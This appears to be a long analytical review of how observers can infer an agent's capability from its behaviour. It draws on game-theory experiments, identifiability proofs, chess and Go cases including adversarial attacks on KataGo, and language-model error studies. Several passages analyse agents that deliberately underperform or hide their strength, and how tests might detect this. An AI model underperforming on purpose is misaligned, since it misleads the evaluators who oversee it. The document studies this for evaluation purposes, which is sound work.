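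| Georganas and colleagues: two undercutting games | 57.6 | 26.3 | 77 |
| Two guessing games | 34.7 | 31.1 | 53 |
| Undercutting and guessing games | 27.3 | 29.4 | 48 |
| Chen and colleagues: ring and guessing games, against computers | 38.2 | 32.9 | 77 |
| Ring and guessing games, against human choices | 41.3 | 40.3 | 73 |

The students' levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games, which are close variants of one another, but there was no positive correlation between their levels in the undercutting games and in the guessing games. Ranking two students by their undercutting games would have predicted no better than chance which of them would reason more deeply in the guessing games.

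Students in Chen and colleagues' experiment appear to have kept their level across the two games more often than chance, whether they faced computers or human choices. Chen and colleagues found this only for students who faced computers, and then only just (p = 0.057), so they concluded that levels become stable once beliefs are fixed. But their chance figures for both conditions look too high. They match the result of drawing both levels from the distribution of each student's lower level across the two games. Drawing each level from its own game's distribution instead, using the published counts, gives chance figures of 26.5% against computers and 31.9% against human choices. Students exceeded these figures by 12 and 9 percentage points, so on this basis fixing beliefs mattered less than they concluded.

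It may still have helped. Each student played in both conditions, so reasoning about computers could have carried over to the human choices. If we count only the condition each group played first, the same person was ahead in 76% of pairs against computers and 66% against human choices.

Beliefs are therefore unlikely to fully explain why the two studies disagree. The studies also used different games and different methods of assigning levels. Chen and colleagues counted rounds of elimination, while Georganas and colleagues looked for the level whose predicted choices were closest to the actual ones. Georganas and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that people have several ways of approaching a game and only some games lead them to reason step by step about their opponent.

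### Players who fit no known model

Even the closest level may describe a player's guesses poorly. In Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, only 14% of guesses exactly matched the prediction of level 1, 2 or 3 or of the equilibrium. The statistical procedure assigned a level to the rest anyway. It tends to assign level 1 even to random data, because the model allows level-1 players a wide spread of guesses. These players think the opponent might do anything, so they expect to lose little by guessing inaccurately. Some players classified as level 1 may therefore have had no strategy.

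In an earlier experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford with similar guessing games, 49% of guesses were exact matches. Participants had to pass a test on finding the best reply before playing, and Georganas and colleagues suspect that this training prompted some of them to reason in levels. If so, the same person could look like a clear level-2 player in one laboratory but fit no particular level in another.

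Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016) asked in *Who is Strategic?* whether people whom no model fits are following a rule that researchers have yet to discover. Stanford students played 20 guessing games against each other. Known models, including level-k and equilibrium play, described 30% of the students well enough to classify them. Then, without warning, the students faced the same games again. Some had to reproduce their earlier guesses and others had to give the best reply to them, all without seeing those guesses.

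Students who had followed a definite rule should be able to apply it again. Most of the unclassified students gave fewer than 8 good answers out of 20, while the classified students were far more likely to reach 8. Students in a control group who could see their old guesses almost always found the best reply, so poor arithmetic was not the reason. Many unclassified students therefore seem to have had no fixed rule, but calling them level 0 would underestimate them, because they could work out a good answer once they knew what the opponent would do.

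Some students used a rule that no known model describes. Known models described more than two-thirds of the students who did well at replying to their past selves, but only 40% of those who did well at reproducing their guesses. Fragiadakis and colleagues infer that most of the undiscovered rules are rules of thumb, which a person can repeat without thinking about the opponent. Such a rule can produce the same guess as level 1, and an observer would then credit the player with a step of reasoning they didn't take.

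### Cognitive ability and thinking time

Several studies find that level is related to other measures of ability, which would not be expected if level were only a matter of belief and habit. In a 2009 experiment by Burnham and colleagues, reviewed by Georganas and colleagues, people who scored higher on a 20-minute test of cognitive ability guessed considerably closer to the equilibrium. Low scorers averaged close to 50, as one would expect if they often did not get as far as the first step of reasoning.

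Chen and colleagues found that, when beliefs were held fixed, deeper reasoners did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions whose obvious answers are wrong, and on a task that rewards thinking ahead to one's own later choices. Short-term memory was not significantly related to level of reasoning, but an earlier study of 67 people by Devetag and Warglien had found a modest link between memory and good replies to a computer that always played the equilibrium.

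Georganas and colleagues gave students five quizzes, including an IQ test and a memory test, and found that the quizzes generally failed to predict a student's level. But the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted how much money a student's choices would earn against the other participants. Level-2 students earned the most because most of the others were level 1, and students who played at level 3 or the equilibrium earned less. A very capable player in this group would have chosen like a level-2 player, so the fact that quiz scores didn't rise steadily with level is only weak evidence that ability doesn't matter.

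Thinking time is another clue. Chong and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who took longer over a series of 22 games tended to have higher levels, according to Georganas and colleagues' review. This supports the idea that higher levels involve more computation, which can't be inferred from a choice alone. Someone who guesses 22 after a second may have picked a number she liked, but if she thinks for a minute first, she is more likely to have reasoned her way to it.

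But time, like the search budgets estimated from chess games, measures how much thinking a player did, not how capable she is. A person who needs a minute for two steps is probably a weaker reasoner than one who needs five seconds. Someone may also see at once that the equilibrium is 0 and spend the minute wondering how clever the others are. Practice also raised average levels in the second half of the same experiment, so an observer who compared a newcomer with an experienced player would mistake experience for ability.

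### What one game can show

An observer learns most from a single game when the player reaches the top level and is unlikely to have done so by luck. To reach the top level in the ring games, a student had to choose correctly in all eight positions. A student who recognized only player 4's best option and chose at random in the other six positions would succeed once in 729 attempts. Against the computers, 74 students reached the top level, and 52 of them (70%) also reached it in the guessing games, compared with 16% of the remaining students. The likelihood ratio is about 5.5, so reaching the top level in the ring games raises the probability that a student will reach it in the guessing games from 30% to 70%.

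Lower levels were much less informative. Students who took one step in the ring games reached the top level in the guessing games 13% of the time, compared with 16% for students who took two steps, so knowing which of these two levels a student had shown barely helped predict whether they would reach the top. Only 5 of the 73 students who took two steps in the ring games took exactly two in the guessing games.

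A poor result in one game does not rule out high ability. Of the 88 students who reached the highest level in the guessing games, 36 had not reached it in the ring games, although they faced the same kind of computer opponent in both. In ordinary play, where players are not told what their opponents are like, an observer has even less reason to treat a low level as the limit of a player's ability.

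## Why can the same actions fit a capable agent and a weak one?

The estimates of planning depth and level in the last two sections relied on knowing that players wanted to win or to earn as much as they could. To an observer who doesn't know this, a chess player who loses may be weak and trying to win, or strong and trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can settle such questions unless the observer also assumes something about the agent's goals or how it plans. They were studying how to infer people's preferences, but their result applies equally to capability.

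### One policy, many explanations

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as the output of a planner, which is whatever turns the agent's goal into actions:

p(R) = π

Here π is the policy, p is the planner, and R is the goal, written as a reward for each action in each situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, along with its biases and mistakes. An observer who watches long enough can learn π but can't see p or R, and every pair of p and R that produces π fits the observed actions equally well.

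A chess player might avoid shallow traps but fall into any trap more than two moves deep. Both a player who wants to win but searches only two moves ahead and a grandmaster who wants to pass for a beginner would play this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three stranger pairs that fit any policy whatsoever:

- A perfect planner has a goal that rewards exactly the actions the agent takes, with 1 for each of them and 0 for anything else. The chess player has then never made a mistake, because he wanted to fall into those traps.
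- A perfectly perverse planner always picks the action with the lowest reward, and has the opposite goal, with −1 for each action the agent takes and 0 for anything else. The player now gets every move wrong.
- A planner that ignores goals produces the same actions whatever the goal is, so the goal can be zero everywhere. The player wants nothing, and trying would make no difference to how he plays.

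A real chess player's moves are consistent with all of these accounts, though nobody would believe any of them. Judged by how far he falls short of his own goal, the player is flawless on one account and as bad as possible on another. More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise.

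The choice rule from the section on board games shows the same ambiguity. If two moves are worth 1 and 0 and b = 2, the player picks the better move 88% of the time. If the moves are instead worth −1 and 0 and b = −2, he picks the same move just as often, but it is now the worse one. The chess studies excluded this possibility by assuming that players want to win and that b is never negative. Even then, b = 1 with moves worth 2 and 0 gives the same 88%. So an observer who doesn't know how much a player cares about the result can't tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless player with a lot at stake.

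*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for choices between two options, where a person may also have a default, a tendency to pick one option without thinking. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time may prefer A and have no default, or may prefer B but have a default towards A that outweighs her preference. If we rule out defaults, we can tell which option she prefers, but not whether she prefers it strongly and pays little attention or prefers it weakly and pays close attention.

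### Why the simplest explanation may not be the true one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure the strange pairs are among the simplest, so Occam's razor does not eliminate them.

Suppose that the simplest pair that fits takes 1,000 lines of code. Adding a line or two to apply its planner to its goal gives the policy. A few more lines can then turn the policy into any of the strange pairs, for example by rewarding whatever the policy does. Each strange pair therefore takes at most slightly more than 1,000 lines, so preferring simpler pairs gives little reason to reject it.

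The same actions also fit a second pair, made by reversing the signs of the true goal and of the planner's response to it. If the true pair describes a player who wants to win and usually does, the second describes a player who wants to lose and is bad at it. The two descriptions differ in length by about two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the strange ones, so that a preference for simplicity would mislead the observer. Their main reason is that a realistic account of a person, unlike the strange pairs, has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, it has to include how much an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

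This argument is weaker than the proof because it shows only that the true pair is complex. The conjecture requires the true pair to be more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour, which is also complex. A program that searches two moves ahead and picks the best result is far shorter than a table of the player's move in every possible position. If the shortest description of the player's behaviour specifies his actual skill and goal, then the true pair is the simplest. But it is still only slightly simpler than its twin, and a change of programming language could reverse the order.

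### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Researchers have tried several ways to supply such assumptions.

An observer who knows the agent's goal only has to infer how the agent plans. A chess player who badly wanted to win and lost twenty games in a row to average opponents is almost certainly weak. To apply this estimate to other tasks, the observer must also assume that the agent plans the same way on them.

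Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach on simulated agents that moved around grids containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Each kind also had a version that made random errors. A neural network learned how an agent plans from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Acting on the inferred rewards would have earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. Assuming instead that the agent planned well apart from random errors gave 79.7%, and assuming perfect planning gave 67.0%.

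If no goals are known, the observer can assume that the agent plans almost perfectly. Shah and colleagues did this by first training the network on simulated perfect planners. With no known rewards, the network then reached 86.4%, compared with only 2.6% without that initial training. Yet the network without the initial training was better at predicting what agents would do in new grids. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the network that had the training. A model can therefore predict an agent well while being wrong about what the agent wants and how well it plans. But an observer who assumes almost perfect planning in order to measure capability has already assumed most of the answer.

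Watching an agent in several environments helps reveal its goal if the agent plans perfectly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a few to learn as much about the goal as is theoretically possible. If the agent's skill is unknown, the strange pairs of planner and goal can fit its behaviour in every environment. Several tasks are still useful to an observer who assumes that the planner and goal stay the same and considers only ordinary goals. For example, a player who wants to win but plans only two moves ahead will avoid shallow traps but may fall into deeper ones, while a strong player who wants to lose will walk into both.

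Another option is to change the incentives. In the box-lifting task, the agent succeeded when the reward was doubled, which showed that its earlier failure had come from low effort. If an agent still fails after the reward is raised, it may be weak, or it may have a reason to fail that matters more to it than the larger reward.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves why an observer might need to intervene in this way. Suppose that a weak rival and a strong one would leave exactly the same record, and that the observer should attack the weak one and guard against the strong one. An observer who relies on the record alone will attack with the same probability in both cases. If that probability is 70%, the observer will be right about weak rivals 70% of the time but about strong rivals only 30% of the time. No rule based on the record alone can be right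 more than half the time about both. The observer can distinguish the two cases by intervening, by using reliable statements from the agent, or by finding good reasons to rule out one case.

The observer can also compare agents who share a goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who pursue the same rewards but differ in how far ahead they plan (their horizon). In its simplest environment, any combination of horizons could explain the behaviour of two experts, given a suitable goal, but only the true horizons fitted the full set of experts. Assuming a shared goal is reasonable for players in a tournament but less so for two sides in a negotiation.

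Measurements inside the agent can provide further evidence. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), brain measurements can distinguish two models that predict the same choices if the models imply different internal calculations. A strong player who loses on purpose may have found the winning move before rejecting it, while a weak player never found it. The observer has to know how the brain represents such a move to use this difference.

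### When nobody sees what the other option would have paid

Even an observer who knows the goal may be unable to tell who is more capable if the record omits what would have happened under other choices. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision maker who repeatedly chooses between options and an adviser who recommends one each time. The main example is a government and its opposition. One of the two has all the other's information and more, and an outside observer wants to know which. The observer sees each choice, each recommendation and the payoff of the chosen option, but never the payoffs of the other options.

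Babichenko's example has a safe option worth 2 and a risky option worth either 1 or 3. Before anyone receives information, the chance that the risky option is worth 3 is 8/15, or about 53%. The risky option is better on average whenever this chance is above 50%. Both agents choose or recommend the option that looks best to them.

In one possible world, the adviser knows more. In two-thirds of rounds the decision maker thinks that the chance of a 3 is 40%, while the adviser knows that it is either 0% or 80%. In the remaining rounds both know that it is 80%. In the other possible world, the decision maker knows more. In two-thirds of rounds the adviser thinks that the chance is 60%, while the decision maker knows that it is either 40% or 80%. In the remaining rounds both know that it is 40%. The two worlds produce the same pattern of choices and advice:

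| Decision maker takes | Adviser recommends | Share of rounds | Chance that risky pays 3 if the adviser knows more | Chance that risky pays 3 if the decision maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/3 | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 1/3 | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 1/3 | 80% | 80% |

The worlds differ only in rounds where the decision maker takes the safe option, and nobody sees what the risky option would have yielded in those rounds. When the two agents disagree, the safe option yields an average of 0.6 less than the risky one if the adviser knows more, and 0.2 more if the decision maker does. The observer sees a payoff of 2 either way, so they can't tell who is better informed even from an infinitely long record. If the observer could see the missing outcomes, ten disagreements might be enough. For example, eight outcomes of 3 and two of 1 would favour the adviser as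 the better-informed agent by about 28 to 1.

Babichenko shows that the observer can tell which agent is better informed if the agents choose simultaneously and care only about being judged the better informed. With two options, the decision maker scores the payoff of her option if the adviser named the same one, and loses that amount if he named the other. She wins the test if her average score is zero or more. She tries to match his choice while he tries to avoid hers, so both must be unpredictable. The right mix of choices depends on what the options are worth. A decision maker who knows less than the adviser will sometimes choose the wrong mix, and he can exploit her mistake. If she knows more, she can always keep her average at zero.

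This test leads to bad decisions because a more valuable option raises the stakes, so the decision maker has to choose it less often. If both agents know that the options are worth 9 and 1, she takes the better one only one time in ten. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no test based on average scores can both identify the better-informed agent and guarantee more than half of the payoff from the best decisions, and tossing a coin already guarantees half. A more complicated test avoids nearly all of this loss by scoring the agents only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and rewarding good decisions in the other rounds.

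If one agent sees the other's choice before choosing, no test based on average scores works in general. An exception is a choice between one safe and one risky option in which the adviser speaks first. A better-informed decision maker can then expose the adviser's error by taking the risky option whenever she knows the advice is wrong. If she chooses first, an adviser who knows that her safe choice was a mistake cannot prove it.

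An observer who can change the rules has easier ways to compare the agents. The observer could have them take turns as decision maker and compare their results, or have both forecast the payoff of the option taken. In the example, the risky option pays 2.6 on average when both agents favour it. In these rounds, a less-informed adviser would forecast 2.2, while a better-informed one would forecast 2.6.

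### Competence and performance

Linguists following Noam Chomsky draw a distinction similar to the one between capability and behaviour. They call a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language competence and the visible use of that knowledge performance. Few people can follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" at first hearing, although it breaks no rule of English grammar. The usual explanation is that listeners know the grammar but run out of working memory. Competence is narrower than capability, because a listener who knows the grammar but has a poor memory may be unable to understand the sentence however hard she tries.

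*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model may receive the word "strawberry" as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of as letters. If it then fails a question about the letters, the cause resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. The paper concludes that an isolated failure rarely rules out an ability.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) doubts that current language models have a gap between ability and performance. People find nested sentences harder with each added level, as we would expect if memory limits them, but according to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a language model handles these sentences. That may be true of grammar, but Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row results do show such a gap, since the same language model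 won more games at higher reasoning effort.

A reply that omits something important looks the same whether the model was unable to provide it or chose not to. *DistressBench* (2026) tried to distinguish these causes in 22 language models that answered people in a crisis, by testing whether each model could tell text that met a requirement from text that did not. Failure to tell them apart accounted for only 4.1% of the lost marks. But recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. When a model received its own description of what was missing, it met the requirement only 53.2% of the time, so some of the omissions may still reflect a lack of ability.

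### Success tells more than failure

A weak player can't choose to beat strong opponents the way a strong player can choose to lose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes this asymmetry. If no single response is right in two situations, an agent that can't tell them apart will get at least one wrong, barring lucky guesses. A test that includes both situations will expose this limitation, but an agent that can tell them apart may also act as if it can't.

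Even given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, wins are better evidence of ability than losses are of inability. Every pair of planner and reward function that fits a record of wins must produce those winning moves, so the agent can evidently play them, whatever it wants. Pairs that fit a record of losses differ in how the agent would play if it wanted something else. The observer still has to rule out luck and outside help, such as a hidden chess program, and success on an easy task shows only a little ability.

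A pass can be much stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability, because a capable agent may not try. Suppose agents without an ability pass a test item 1% of the time by luck. Half of capable agents try and pass 90% of the time, while the other half don't try and fail every item. If an observer initially thinks an agent is 50% likely to be capable, then by Bayes' rule one pass raises that probability to 98%. One failure lowers it to 36%, and five failures in a row lower it only to 34%. If all capable agents tried, a single failure would lower it to 9%.

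Observing more failures doesn't solve this problem. The likelihood ratio can never fall below the share of capable agents who don't try, which here is one half, so the probability that the agent is capable stays above one third. An unusually long run of failures can even be evidence of ability, because an incapable agent should sometimes succeed by luck. Statistical tests for deliberate failure use this fact. In the first section's example, attacking a rival was worthwhile only if the probability that it was strong fell below one third, so with these numbers an observer should not attack after any number of failures.

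## Does confusing behaviour signal high capability?

Confusing behaviour is evidence of high capability only if capable agents confuse their observers more often than incapable ones do. Beginners often can't explain a grandmaster's moves, but that alone doesn't show that an agent whose moves we can't explain is likely to be more capable than we are.

### One agent, two observers

The forum post *more on predicting agents* gives a simple model of confusion. An agent chooses its actions using a polynomial of degree k, a formula in which the highest power of the variable is k. An observer tries to predict the next action but can only represent polynomials up to degree j. If j is at least k, the observer can in principle predict every action after seeing enough of them, but if j is smaller, most of its predictions will be wrong.

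Suppose the agent's actions are the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16. An observer who can only represent straight lines (degree 1) sees 1 and 4 and predicts 7, then sees 4 and 9 and predicts 14, and is wrong both times. An observer who can also represent quadratics (degree 2) predicts the rest correctly after seeing three numbers. If the agent switches to the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64, the second observer sees the first three, predicts 58 instead of 64, and is confused too.

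Confusion therefore shows only that the observer cannot represent the agent's rule. The post suggests using this to compare intelligence, because an agent that can predict its rival without being predictable itself has an advantage. Speed also matters, since a prediction that takes an hour is useless if the action comes in a minute. But the model doesn't include what the actions achieve, and nothing in it makes cubes more useful than squares. One reader objected that by this standard nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator, which is not intelligent at all.

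An observer may also be confused because they lack information that the agent has. A driver who takes a strange detour may simply have heard that a road is closed.

### Complex behaviour without skill

Entropy measures how unpredictable an action is, on average, to an observer who knows the probability p(a) of each action a:

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. A player who shows heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and one who always shows heads has an entropy of 0.

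In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Even a genius can't exploit a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin. But the coin tosser only breaks even on average, including against somebody who shows heads 70% of the time. A capable player who wants to match would notice this habit and show heads every round, earning 0.4 points per round on average. Her choices would then have zero entropy. Against an opponent who could exploit any pattern, she would toss a coin instead. The entropy of her choices therefore depends on her opponent as well as on her ability.

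Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given record. A short program can print a thousand heads, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a thousand fair coin tosses. The first thousand digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can calculate them. Someone who doesn't recognise pi will find the digits unpredictable, so behaviour can be confusing without being complex in this sense.

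Complexity and capability can also occur without each other. A player who picks chess moves at random leaves a complex record but loses to almost everybody. Given unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game.

### A bug and a winning move

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He was winning the first game when Deep Blue's 44th move baffled him. Boyd writes in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* that Kasparov spent the evening trying to explain the move and, with the help of his own chess computer, concluded that Deep Blue was trying to lure him into a long losing sequence. Boyd cites the writer Nate Silver, who argued that Kasparov took the move as "a sign of superior intelligence".

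Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, gave Foo a simpler explanation in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Deep Blue was losing and had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible. At the last second, a bug made it play a random move instead. The move was so bad that the team resigned immediately.

Kasparov had some reason to suspect a deep plan. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell said that the machine examined 100 to 200 million positions per second and sometimes searched 20 or more pairs of moves ahead. Such a machine could easily find a move whose purpose no person would see. But the three readings of the move that Boyd mentions (a deep plan, a deliberate loss to confuse Kasparov, and an attempt to make him overconfident) all treat it as intentional. An observer who doesn't consider malfunction has to choose among clever explanations,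 and will often find one after searching long enough, because a chess position allows so many continuations.

The bug may have affected the rest of the match, but this is disputed. In the second game, Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn. Campbell theorized that Kasparov missed the draw because he overestimated Deep Blue and assumed it would not have allowed one, though Campbell admitted he didn't know whether this was true. Kasparov replied through his aide, Mig Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play.

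Greengard blamed a different move, from the second game. Kasparov had set a trap that computers usually fell for, and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. Kasparov no longer knew what he was facing, so when Deep Blue later made a mistake that allowed a draw, he assumed that it must have seen everything. On both accounts, he overestimated Deep Blue after a move he had not expected. Avoiding the trap with a strong move was real evidence of ability. The random move came from a bug, so it gave Kasparov no reason to think Deep Blue was very strong, even though it was and went on to win the match.

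The program AlphaGo is the opposite case. It plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), about a hundred moves later that stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

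Demis Hassabis leads the company that built AlphaGo, so he is not a neutral source. AlphaGo's win also doesn't prove that the move was the cause, because a strong program can win despite a bad move, and nobody saw how the game would have gone after a normal one. Still, the case shows how little experts could learn from the move alone. Deep Blue and AlphaGo were both strong programs that made an apparent blunder for no visible reason, and observers had no grounds for telling a malfunction from a good plan until they saw what happened next.

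### Do the confusing actions succeed?

Observers can often judge the result of a move even when they can't judge the move itself. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky can only guess each player's next move from his own modest knowledge of chess, so he would make the same guess for both, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but can predict that they will arrive. The passenger only needs to believe that the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the city.

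An observer who knows the agent's goal could therefore test whether confusing behaviour reflects high capability by checking whether the unexplained actions lead to that goal more often than random actions would.

A predictable outcome is evidence of skill only if it would be unlikely by chance. One reader of the essay pointed out that nobody can predict a pinball's path, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another, in the later discussion *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, noted that a long series of coin tosses will predictably come out close to half heads. In both cases, nearly every path leads to the same result. Most sequences of turns, however, don't lead to the airport. If the route had ten junctions with three options each, and only one sequence of turns worked, random turns would succeed once in 59,049 attempts on average.

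An agent can pass the test and still have only a very narrow ability. Another reader gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict. Switching the heating at random would not keep the room at 20°C, so the thermostat passes, even though it is good only at controlling temperature. To find out whether an agent can do more, the observer has to see it succeed in varied circumstances.

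A strong player wins most of her games, including some in which she blundered, so a win after a strange move doesn't show that the move was good. The observer should compare her results after strange moves with her usual results from similar positions, which takes many games.

In the first section's example, strong players made a surprising move 10% of the time and weak players 30%. Suppose the observer can also see whether a surprising move pays off:

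| What the observer sees | Strong players | Weak players | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "strong", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising move, result unknown | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 25% |
| Surprising move that pays off | 8% | 2% | 4 | 80% |
| Surprising move that does not pay off | 2% | 28% | 1/14 | 7% |

With these numbers, a surprising move is evidence of weakness until the result is known. Success then makes it good evidence of strength, while failure makes it much stronger evidence of weakness. Seeing the result helps an observer decide whether to attack, if attacking gains 2 against a weak rival and loses 4 against a strong one. Attacking right after the surprising move gains 0.5 on average. If waiting has no downside, the observer can stay on guard in the quarter of cases where the move succeeds and attack in the rest, where the average gain is 1.6. The average gain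 from waiting is therefore 1.2 across all cases.

The observer also has to wait long enough to see whether a surprising move succeeds. The value of AlphaGo's stone took about a hundred moves to become clear. If half of all successes come after the observer has stopped watching, 6% of a strong player's moves and 29% of a weak player's will be surprising moves that seem to have failed. After such a move, the probability that the player is strong is 17% instead of 7%, so an observer who mistakes delayed successes for failures will be too confident that the player is weak.

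### Strange play that beats one kind of opponent

Some programs win at Go by playing strangely, though they don't play it well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. During training, each program, called an adversary, plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and can check how KataGo's neural network would respond to a move.

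The most successful attack lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 64 times as much per move as it needs for superhuman play. One of the researchers behind the original attack learned to carry it out without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

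Tseng and colleagues call the original adversary's strategy weak. Amateurs easily learn to recognise the ring, and novices need little explanation to learn how to defend against it, so the adversary should lose to any amateur who knows the trick.

The adversary passes the outcome test against KataGo, since its odd moves lead to wins far more often than chance. An observer who saw only those games would greatly overestimate its ability, and an Elo rating based on them would be far too high. A score of 97% corresponds to a rating about 600 points above the opponent's, which would make the adversary the best Go player in the world by a wide margin. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones.

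KataGo's developers and Tseng's team tried to remove the weakness. From December 2022, KataGo trained on positions that contained the ring. Tseng and colleagues also trained a version through nine rounds in which the attacker and KataGo took turns adapting to each other. Both defences worked against the attacks that KataGo had trained on, but newly trained adversaries still won most of their games:

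| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Computing power used to train the attack, relative to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Training on positions with rings | "Gift" attack | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Variant of the ring attack | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack trained separately | 81% | Under 5% |

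More search helped KataGo somewhat. When it searched about a thousand times as much as superhuman play requires, the last adversary from the nine rounds won only 42% of games. A third defence, which replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design, also lost to ring attacks. These results cover defences up to mid-2024.

The "gift" attack also makes KataGo behave oddly. KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Tseng and colleagues find this strange, because KataGo trained with that rule and the gift would not have helped it even without the rule. The move is a mistake by a program that nearly always outplays people, so an observer can't assume that a strong agent's inexplicable moves have a hidden purpose.

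### How unpredictability varies with ability

If unpredictability signals capability, more capable people should produce less predictable sequences. In *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25* (2017), Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues studied this with 3,429 volunteers aged 4 to 91. The volunteers did five short online tasks, such as making up 10 rolls of a die, or 12 coin tosses that would look random to somebody else. The researchers estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of each sequence. Nobody can compute this exactly, but researchers can estimate it for short sequences by running huge numbers of small programs and counting how often each sequence comes out.

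Average complexity rose through childhood, peaked around 25, fell slowly until about 60 and then dropped faster. Gauvrit and colleagues point out that higher mental abilities follow a similar curve. Inventing a random sequence takes attention and self-control, because a person has to keep resisting habits such as counting upwards.

This only weakly supports the claim. The researchers did not test the volunteers' intelligence. Age explained only about 2% of the differences in complexity, and education had no significant effect. The volunteers were also trying to be random, so their scores show how well people produce randomness on request, not whether capable people are harder to predict when pursuing another goal.

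The measure itself may also be misleading, because a high score could reflect a common human bias towards balanced choices. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* found that sequences invented by people scored higher on this kind of measure than truly random ones. A short sequence tends to score highly if it contains every option about equally often. People may balance their choices in this way, whereas dice often repeat a number and miss others.

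Research on language models separates unpredictable mistakes from consistent ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Incoherence" here means variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose error is all variance.

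Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. This held even among attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained only by hard questions leading to longer reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. An observer should therefore not take long, winding reasoning as a sign of a more capable model.

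The effect of model size depended on the task. On a general knowledge test, larger models in the Qwen3 family of language models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models had less error overall, but variance made up a greater share of it.

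A larger model can be more incoherent than a smaller one and still behave more predictably overall. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large model has 0.05 of each. Incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, even though variance halves. Erratic behaviour would still be evidence that the agent is the small model. The finding is more useful to an observer who already knows that the agent has failed at something hard, because an erratic failure is then no reason to rule out a capable agent.

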